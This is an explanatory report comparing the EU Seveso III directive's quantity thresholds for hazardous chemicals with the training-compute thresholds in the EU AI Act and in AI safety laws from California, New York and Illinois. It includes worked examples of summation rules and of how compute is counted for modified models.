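# Training-compute thresholds for AI and stored-quantity thresholds for hazardous chemicals

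## How the two kinds of law sort what they regulate

Some safety laws regulate an activity more or less strictly depending on how much of something it involves. Since 1982, the European Union has required operators of chemical sites to do more to prevent and prepare for accidents if their sites hold more tonnes of listed dangerous substances. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois apply the same method to artificial intelligence, singling out certain AI models, or the companies that build them, largely by the amount of computation used in training.

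Both kinds of law use quantity as a proxy for danger, which is much harder to measure. This is practical because a company can count tonnes or arithmetic operations before anything goes wrong. Chemical regulators have more than forty years of experience with the method, while AI regulators have less than two.

### The Seveso directives

In 1976 dioxin escaped from a factory at Seveso, near Milan, and spread across the countryside. Nobody died, but many animals had to be slaughtered and the land became unusable, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012). Other serious accidents happened at Flixborough in the United Kingdom (1974), Beek in the Netherlands (1975) and Velbert in Germany (1979). The British, Dutch and Italian governments were already planning laws of their own, and the first Seveso directive, in 1982, was partly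 an attempt to keep national procedures comparable. (A directive obliges each EU member state to pass national law that achieves a common result.)

Later accidents shaped the thresholds. In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people, and in 1987 the Community added substances to the directive and lowered the thresholds for others. A chemical spill into the Rhine from the Sandoz plant at Basel in 1986 led to a further amendment that covered more warehouses. In 1996 a second directive, Seveso II, replaced the first. It made safety reports public, linked accident prevention to land-use planning and allowed authorities to stop a site from operating if its paperwork was missing. The European Commission had by then analysed 130 major accidents since 1982. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy, it concluded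 that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95 per cent of them, which helps to explain why so many of the duties concern management and planning.

The law in force today is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, which member states have applied since June 2015. It regulates the "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. A refinery's tanks, pipework, warehouses and private railway sidings all belong to one establishment. The directive excludes military sites, pipelines outside establishments, most transport and most mining.

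Chemical thresholds apply to the largest quantity of a substance that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Suppose 100,000 tonnes of petrol pass through a depot each year, but the depot never holds more than 2,000 tonnes at once. It counts as holding 2,000 tonnes, which is below the 2,500 tonnes at which duties begin for petrol. The operator must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control. The dioxin at Seveso formed this way, in a reactor that overheated.

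Duties begin at a "qualifying quantity", and each substance normally has one for the lower tier and a larger one for the upper tier. An annex to the directive lists 21 hazard categories, such as flammable gases, and 48 entries for named substances, whose own quantities replace those of their category. A site enters the lower tier at 10 tonnes of chlorine and the upper tier at 25. The thresholds are 500 and 5,000 tonnes for methanol, and 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, a poison gas used to make plastics. Six named entries have only an upper-tier quantity, so a site that reaches it goes straight into the upper tier. The smallest is one kilogram, for dioxins and related compounds. A summation rule covers sites that hold several substances, each below its own threshold.

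In 2022 there were 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). About 57 per cent were in the lower tier and 43 per cent in the upper. Many were not chemical factories. Power generation and supply was the largest category of activity, at 15 per cent, followed by fuel storage and by wholesale and retail.

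### What each tier requires of a chemical site

Every operator in the scheme must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. The first formal duty for the operator of a lower-tier site is to send the authorities a notification listing the substances, their quantities and physical form, the activity on the site, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. For a new site, the operator must send it a reasonable time before construction or operation begins.

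The operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy, follow it and review it at least every five years. Basic information about the site must be permanently available to the public, including the hazardous substances present and the date of the last inspection. Inspectors visit at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different programme after a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

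An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report. In it, the operator identifies possible accident scenarios, shows that the necessary measures are in place, and gives the authority enough information to judge what may be built nearby. The authority examines the report, sends the operator its conclusions and can, where appropriate, forbid the site to open or continue operating.

At this level, the operator must also draw up an internal emergency plan for the site. Public authorities must draw up an external plan for the surrounding area unless they decide, with reasons, that the site does not need one. Both plans must be tested at least every three years. People who could be affected by an accident, as well as schools and hospitals, must receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask. The normal interval between inspections shortens to one year.

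Compliance with these duties has been mixed. The European Commission found that during 2019–2022 an average of 96 per cent of upper-tier sites either had an external emergency plan or had permission to do without one. But in 2022 the authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the existing plans within the previous three years, which member states mostly attributed to the pandemic. On average, authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year and had the rest on inspection programmes based on an appraisal of their hazards.

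### Counting the computation in an AI model

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input such as a question. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one multiplication or addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps used to train a model is its training compute.

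The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4.

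Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One of the best chips of the time could sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training and would need about 3,000 years to do this alone, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. The compute estimate is nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens would use almost exactly 10^23 FLOP.

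The formula is only a first approximation. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts in the calculation. The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers usually train a model further afterwards to make it more useful or better behaved, which adds to the total compute.

An operator who permanently keeps less of a hazardous chemical on site may drop to the lower tier or leave the scheme altogether. A model's training compute cannot fall, because it counts computation already done, and further training adds to it.

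### The AI thresholds and their duties

The EU's AI Act applies its first set of duties to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this class, but the Commission gave an indicative one in its guidelines of July 2025. Under that threshold, a model counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider, normally the company that puts the model on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of most free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

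A stricter class covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, a model is presumed to have these capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can place a model in the class by decision even if its training compute is below that threshold.

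The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In addition to the ordinary duties, the provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

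These EU duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many of its other rules, but the law firm Steptoe notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

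California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The same figure appeared in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The law regulates the developer, and a company counts as a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

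Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. "Catastrophic risk" means, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as through the model's help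 with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the compute threshold leads to a second set of thresholds, which the company sets itself. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

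The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, but the text in AGORA sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The company's safety staff can still sue over retaliation.

New York's law is now close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same 10^26 and $500 million tests. Its main duties are also the same, except that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement,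 renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Penalties, again for large developers only, reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration had opened by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties, including a yearly independent audit, start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two tests as California and New York. It would also require incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from 2027. Large developers would have to publish a framework from 2028 and pay an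 outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment could not depend on the audit's result.

The table places the tiers side by side. Chlorine and petrol stand in for the whole Seveso list.

| Law | First level begins at | Main duties | Second level begins at | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
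| Seveso III | Lower tier: for example, 10 tonnes of chlorine or 2,500 tonnes of petrol | Notification, prevention policy, public information, inspection every three years | Upper tier: for example, 25 tonnes of chlorine or 25,000 tonnes of petrol | Safety report, internal and external emergency plans, safety instructions for neighbours, yearly inspection |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
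| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, summaries of risk assessments, civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the law's running costs |
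| Illinois act (from January 2027; engrossed text) | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure statement; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 |

### Many thresholds against few, and the revenue test

The two systems differ more in detail than the table shows. Seveso III has 69 entries, most with two figures each, and the figures reflect a judgement about how hazardous each entry is. At the lower tier, one tonne of chlorine uses up as much of its threshold as 50 tonnes of methanol, and one tonne of phosgene as much as about 1,700 tonnes of methanol. The AI laws have three figures between them: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26. They take some account of what a model is for, since they cover only general-purpose models, and the EU's 10^23 guideline also depends on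 the type of output. But once a model is in scope, every operation counts the same, whether the training data was poetry or virology.

The gaps between tiers also differ. In Seveso III, the upper-tier threshold is always between two and ten times the lower one. The EU's two AI thresholds are a hundred times apart, and the American states have only one computing threshold.

California's AI law assigns duties to developers partly by revenue. Seveso III has no equivalent test, so 25 tonnes of chlorine put a site in the upper tier whether it belongs to a family firm or a multinational. The EU's AI Act does not use revenue to classify models either. Under California's law, if two companies trained identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, the one with $600 million in revenue would have to publish a framework, while the one with $400 million would not. Money from investors is not revenue, so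 a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a very large model and have only the lighter duties.

California's legislature explained in the act that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test therefore mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply, and adds little information about how dangerous a model is. The legislature seems to have recognised this weakness, because it also found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. New York's law originally used computation to define its large developers too. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

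## A warehouse that holds several dangerous chemicals

Suppose a warehouse holds 8 tonnes of chlorine and 15 tonnes of a pesticide ingredient in hazard category H2, the less severe of the two Seveso III categories for acutely toxic substances. Duties begin at 10 tonnes for chlorine and at 50 tonnes for H2, so neither chemical reaches its own threshold. But the warehouse is in the lower tier because the operator must count the two chemicals together.

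### Adding up the shares

Tonnes of chlorine and tonnes of pesticide ingredient are not equally dangerous, so the summation rule in Annex I of the European Union's directive first turns each quantity into a share of its own threshold:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

Each q is the quantity of a substance on the site and each Q is its qualifying quantity. The operator first calculates the sum using the upper-tier qualifying quantities. If the result is below 1, the operator calculates it again using the lower-tier ones.

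| Substance | Quantity held | Lower-tier threshold | Share | Upper-tier threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 8 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 0.8 | 25 tonnes | 0.32 |
| Substance in category H2 | 15 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.3 | 200 tonnes | 0.075 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | | 0.395 |

The operator would have to cut the chlorine to less than 7 tonnes to leave the scheme, because a total of exactly 1 is still covered. With the same amount of pesticide ingredient, it would reach the upper tier at a little over 23 tonnes of chlorine.

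The result depends on which threshold the operator uses for chlorine, a named substance that would otherwise belong to H2. *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), agreed between the Seveso Expert Group and the European Commission's staff, states that a named substance keeps its own threshold in the sum. If chlorine took the H2 threshold instead, the sum would be 23/50, or 0.46, and the law would not cover the warehouse. The document's answers are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive means, but they are the closest thing to a shared interpretation.

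A site that is already in the lower tier must also add up its shares of the upper-tier thresholds. *FAQs by Regulation*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive on the regulations that brought Seveso III into British law, gives the example of a site with 10 tonnes of acetylene and 20 tonnes of other flammable gases. Either quantity alone is enough to put the site in the lower tier. The upper-tier threshold is 50 tonnes for each, so the shares are 0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 0.6, which is less than 1, so the site stays in the lower tier.

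### Separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards

The operator runs the calculation three times. The health sum covers poisonous substances, the physical sum covers substances that can burn, explode or feed a fire, and the environmental sum covers substances toxic to aquatic life. The site is in a tier if any of the sums reaches 1.

A second warehouse holds 30 tonnes of an H2 substance that has no other listed hazard and 25 tonnes of propane, whose lower threshold is 50 tonnes. The health sum is 0.6 and the physical sum is 0.5, so the site is outside the scheme. A single sum would have been 1.1. The scheme uses separate sums because the propane does not add to the amount of poison that could escape, and the poison does not make an explosion larger.

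Many chemicals have more than one hazard and appear in more than one sum. Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday (2015), in *COMAH 2015*, a paper from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, count chlorine in the health and environmental sums but not in the physical one. A substance with its own entry has the same threshold in every sum, while a substance without one takes the strictest threshold that applies to it within each sum, so its health and environmental thresholds may differ. They also report that people in industry find these calculations confusing.

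As a result, a tonne of chlorine counts ten times as much towards the environmental sum as a tonne of most substances in the most severe aquatic category, which have a threshold of 100 tonnes. This is odd, because chlorine's 10-tonne threshold presumably reflects the danger of breathing it in. The 8 tonnes in the first warehouse also add 0.8 to the environmental sum, and another 25 tonnes of an aquatic substance with the 100-tonne threshold would take that sum to 1.05.

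Some entries do not fit the division into three sums. One lists 17 carcinogens with a joint lower threshold of half a tonne, and the operator adds up everything on that list whatever its other hazards. In HSE's example, 0.3 tonnes of 2-naphthylamine, which harms aquatic life, and 0.2 tonnes of dimethyl sulphate, which is acutely toxic, together put a site in the lower tier. The directive leaves the categories for substances that react dangerously with water out of all three sums. A site could hold 90 tonnes of a chemical that reacts violently with water and 90 tonnes of another that gives off flammable gas when wet. Each is below its 100-tonne threshold, and the operator does not add them together unless they have other listed hazards that require it.

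### What counts as present

For each substance, the operator enters the largest quantity that is, or is likely to be, on the site at once. According to the Seveso Expert Group, national practice determines whether the operator uses the quantity it expects, the quantity its permit allows or the full capacity of its storage, including any unfilled space.

A site that exceeds a threshold for a few weeks is in the scheme for those weeks, with no grace period. The Expert Group suggests that operators whose stocks briefly fall below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, since otherwise they might have to resubmit their notifications and safety reports.

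The directive excludes transport and the temporary storage directly related to it, which matters to warehouses that hold goods in transit. The Expert Group was asked about a warehouse with 20 tonnes of substances in H1, the most severe category for acute poisons. The operator described 16 of those tonnes as merely passing through. The thresholds for H1 are 5 and 20 tonnes, so the warehouse would be in the upper tier if the 16 tonnes counted and not covered by the directive if they didn't. The group answered that all 20 tonnes count, because the exclusion is for necessary stops outside establishments, and the purpose of a warehouse is to store things. By contrast, an airport does not count the fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft, though it does count the fuel in its own storage and pipes.

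Operators may ignore a quantity that is no more than 2 per cent of the relevant threshold, provided that it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2 per cent of the lower-tier threshold is 200 kilograms. A drum next to the propane tanks would have to be counted however little it held.

The rule refers to substances present "only" in such quantities, which left it unclear whether an operator with a large stock of chlorine could ignore a small amount in a distant building. The Expert Group decided that it could. But HSE warns that an operator cannot escape the law by keeping a chemical in many small vessels, each well below 2 per cent, because their total counts. The two answers are compatible if the exemption depends on whether a small quantity is truly isolated, not on the size of its container. HSE sets no minimum distance and expects a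 risk assessment that covers the properties of the substances, the possible accidents and any protective measures.

A chemical with two hazards may be exempt from the sum for one but not the other. Suppose an isolated store holds 1.5 tonnes of a substance that falls in both H2 and the most severe aquatic category. The store holds 3 per cent of the substance's health threshold and 1.5 per cent of its environmental one, so the substance counts only in the health sum. The exemption is usually harmless, but it has no overall limit. Fifty different substances at exactly 2 per cent each would add up to a full threshold, and if all were isolated, the operator could ignore them all.

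### Mixtures and working conditions

Most industrial chemicals are mixtures, and the operator generally counts the weight of the whole mixture, not just its dangerous ingredient. The exception is explosive articles such as fireworks, for which the operator uses the net explosive content if it is known. Whether a mixture counts at all depends on its classification under CLP, the EU system for classifying chemicals by hazard.

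Dilution can therefore move a site closer to the threshold or further from it. Ten tonnes of an H2 liquid use up 0.2 of the lower-tier threshold. If the operator mixes it with 30 tonnes of water and the mixture still belongs in H2, the share rises to 0.8, although the site holds no more poison. With enough water, the mixture loses the classification and the share drops to zero. A very small amount of a very toxic ingredient can be enough to keep a mixture in H2. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues estimated that about 0.04 per cent could be enough for an inhaled vapour, and about 1 per cent for a substance absorbed through the skin.

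The treatment of a mixture is less clear when one ingredient is a named substance. The Expert Group considers a methanol solution to be methanol as long as it has the same hazard classifications as the pure chemical. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues thought a mixture should generally have the threshold for its own hazard category, unless it was close to 100 per cent pure or the substance's entry gave a concentration, as the one for formaldehyde does. The lower threshold for a strong methanol solution would be 500 tonnes as methanol but 50 tonnes in the category for substances that damage particular organs, so 100 tonnes would have a share of 0.2 under the Expert Group's view and 2 under the other.

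The same liquid can also have several thresholds on one site, depending on how the operator uses it. The Expert Group considered a plant with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable solvent, at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. It told operators to treat these as if they were different substances. The upper-tier thresholds are 50,000, 200 and 50 tonnes respectively, which gives

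5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25

The 5,000 tonnes in storage are enough by themselves to put the plant in the lower tier. In the upper-tier sum, the 5 tonnes of boiling-hot solvent count as much as the 5,000 tonnes in storage. If the strictest threshold had applied to all the o-xylene, the sum would have been about 100.

### Where one site ends and the next begins

The thresholds apply to an establishment, so one operator cannot treat two buildings on the same site as separate stores. But the sum includes only the chemicals under that operator's control. If two companies on either side of a fence each hold 8 tonnes of chlorine, each has a share of 0.8 and neither is in the scheme. A single company holding all 16 tonnes on the same land would have a share of 1.6 and would be in the scheme. A company could therefore avoid the scheme by splitting its stock between separate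 operators.

The directive deals with neighbouring establishments in a different way, through what it calls domino effects. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, gives the example of an explosion at one establishment that sends a projectile through a tank of dangerous material at another. Most countries in the scheme have industrial parks, ports or similar areas where this could happen and where no single operator controls the whole risk.

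Under European Union rules, the authority must identify sites where a major accident could be more likely or more serious because of their location, their closeness to one another and their stocks. The operators of these sites must exchange information and account for the overall hazard in their prevention policies and in any safety reports and emergency plans they have. They must also cooperate in informing the public and any neighbouring sites outside the scheme.

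None of this changes any site's tier. The duty also applies only to sites that are already establishments, so it would not cover the two companies with 8 tonnes of chlorine each. A regulated plant next door would have to describe them in its notification if it had the details, but they would have no matching duty to the plant.

### Whether the shares are comparable

Adding shares makes sense if a full threshold of one substance is about as dangerous as a full threshold of another, and if half a threshold of one plus half a threshold of the other is about as dangerous as a full threshold of either. AI laws add up training compute without converting it into shares, because they treat every operation as identical.

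The first assumption has some support. In *Flixborough versus Seveso*, Wilson used a study of past accidents and simple calculations to find the quantities of different chemicals that posed a similar hazard. Wilson treated quantities as equivalent if they could produce a damage zone of one square kilometre, whether through an explosion, as at Flixborough, or a toxic release, as at Seveso. The results broadly agreed with the quantities in regulations that the UK was then proposing. This shows that regulators can put very different dangers on one rough scale, but it does not validate the thresholds in today's directive, which does not show how legislators derived them. The Government of Canada has published its reasoning in *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*, which has separate methods for toxic, flammable and explosive substances and a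 section on the limitations of the results.

The EU's figures do not fit both assumptions exactly, as a comparison of the tiers shows. One tonne of chlorine counts for as much as 50 tonnes of methanol at the lower tier, but for as much as 200 tonnes at the upper tier. If danger grew in proportion to tonnage and each threshold marked an equal danger, the ratio would be the same in both tiers. Either the thresholds are not equally dangerous or danger does not rise in step with tonnage, and in the second case adding shares can only be an approximation. (For explosions, at least, the distance at which damage occurs grows much more slowly than the quantity.)

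The entry for dioxins covers several compounds, and the operator multiplies the weight of each by a factor for its toxicity. The factor is 1 for the most toxic, the one released at Seveso, and 0.0003 for the least toxic, so a kilogram of the first counts as much as about 3.3 tonnes of the second. Category H2 has no such adjustment, so a powder in sealed drums and a liquid that evaporates quickly have the same 50-tonne threshold if both are in that category, though the vapour could travel much further in an accident.

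The sum also doesn't depend on where the chemicals are stored. It is the same for two chemicals on neighbouring shelves, which one fire could release together, as for two at opposite ends of a refinery.

### Reactions and fires

Two chemicals can be more dangerous together than the sum of their shares suggests, because they may react. Suppose a warehouse holds 90 tonnes of industrial bleach, a 12 per cent solution of sodium hypochlorite, and 35 tonnes of ordinary hydrochloric acid. The bleach has a share of 0.9 in the environmental sum. The acid counts towards none of the sums, because the list has no category for corrosive substances. But the two react to form chlorine, and if all the bleach reacted, it would release slightly more than 10 tonnes, enough for the lower tier.

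The summation rule does not account for this, but the chlorine may still count, because the duty to include substances that could foreseeably form in an accident also applies to storage. HSE takes "reasonable to foresee" to mean what an average person believes could or might happen. For two stored chemicals that could produce a noxious gas, it tells operators to consider how close together they are and whether they are in large tanks or many small packages. A complete reaction in the bleach warehouse is very unlikely, and an operator who kept the acid in a separate building could reasonably count much less chlorine, or none. HSE accepts that operators in similar circumstances may reach different conclusions, so the tier of such a site depends on judgement about accidents as well as on tonnage.

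Fire can connect hazards that the directive adds up separately. In 1986, a fire broke out in a Sandoz warehouse, and the water that firefighters used on it washed pesticides into the Rhine. A warehouse today could hold 45 tonnes of an H2 pesticide and 45 tonnes of propane. Its health and physical sums would each be 0.9, so it would be outside the scheme, even though burning propane could spread the pesticide. The sums also leave out wooden pallets and plastic packaging, which could feed the same fire.

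An upper-tier operator has to address such possibilities in its safety report, which the warehouse with the pesticide and the propane does not have to write. The Expert Group expects the report to evaluate the true hazard of each substance and to mention even the small, isolated quantities that the 2 per cent rule left out of the sum.

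## A model built on another model

A company that wants its own AI model can usually build on an existing one. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further, merge it with another or use its answers to train a smaller one. The new model's abilities come partly from the company's own computation and partly from someone else's, so a law with a compute threshold needs a rule for how much of each to count.

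### What counts in the EU

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers.

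Training usually has several stages. Pretraining, the main run, takes most of the compute in most models. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Compute from all three stages counts toward the threshold, and the provider must keep counting after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of pretraining as work on the same model. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider later added 10^24 FLOP of training.

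Developers also train models on synthetic data, material written by an AI model. The computation used to write it counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes computation spent on discarded material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the computation used to generate all 100.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can decide which class a model is in. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses another model, with 400 billion parameters, to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Training the first model on the best tenth of that data adds 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer had found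 the same data on a public website, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24, which is below it. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including what the developer discards | Yes |
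| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that serves as a teacher | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |

Outside experts had suggested a narrower count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended leaving out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. Such data is much like any other dataset, and an auditor would struggle to work out which model generated it. But they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

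The guidelines use a narrower measure for the 10^23 threshold, counting only computation that contributes "directly" to updating the parameters. How one interprets that word can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in training and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the choice of moves would omit more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the program's current state determined the moves, which would have been of little use for training a different model.

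### California's shorter definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run toward the 10^26 total, along with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not specify how to treat synthetic data, teacher models or merged models.

New York's law now has the same wording. The law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training could therefore take a model over the threshold even if the first run did not. For example, a developer that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

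It is less clear whether the act applies if a second company does the later training. The model's total is still 1.1 × 10^26, but California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The second company has used only 2 × 10^25 itself, so the act may not cover it. The act does not cover the first company, because its own model stopped at 9 × 10^25. On another reading, the act covers the second company because the definition of the total includes the original run, whoever carried it out. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

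### The one-third rule

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

If a base model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third mark is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it is below the mark and does not take on a provider's duties. The original provider keeps its duties for the base model. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the mark. Because the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in that class too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the other duties of the class.

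The two companies may be closer than they look. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a margin of error of 30 per cent. An estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25, and an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, so either company could be above or below the threshold of 10^25.

If the base model is an ordinary general-purpose model, a company that exceeds the threshold has much lighter duties, which cover only its own changes. It must document the modification, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data.

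If a company cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute the threshold for that model's class.

| Base model | Original compute | One-third mark |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk | Known: 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Systemic-risk | Unknown | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose | Known: 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
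| Other general-purpose | Unknown | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is usually much stricter. Without a figure for the base model, the company that used 0.9 × 10^25 would be at nearly three times the mark and have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. In the last two rows, the missing figure lowers the mark by a factor of 60. A modifier's legal position can therefore depend on whether another company has published the base model's parameter and token counts.

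It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control of the parameters may be an important factor.

The one-third threshold is relative because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would be enough to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, a third would be enough for 0.8 trillion more. In each case, the modifier reaches the threshold with about a third as much data as the original developer used. An absolute threshold would let companies change small models much more before the duties began.

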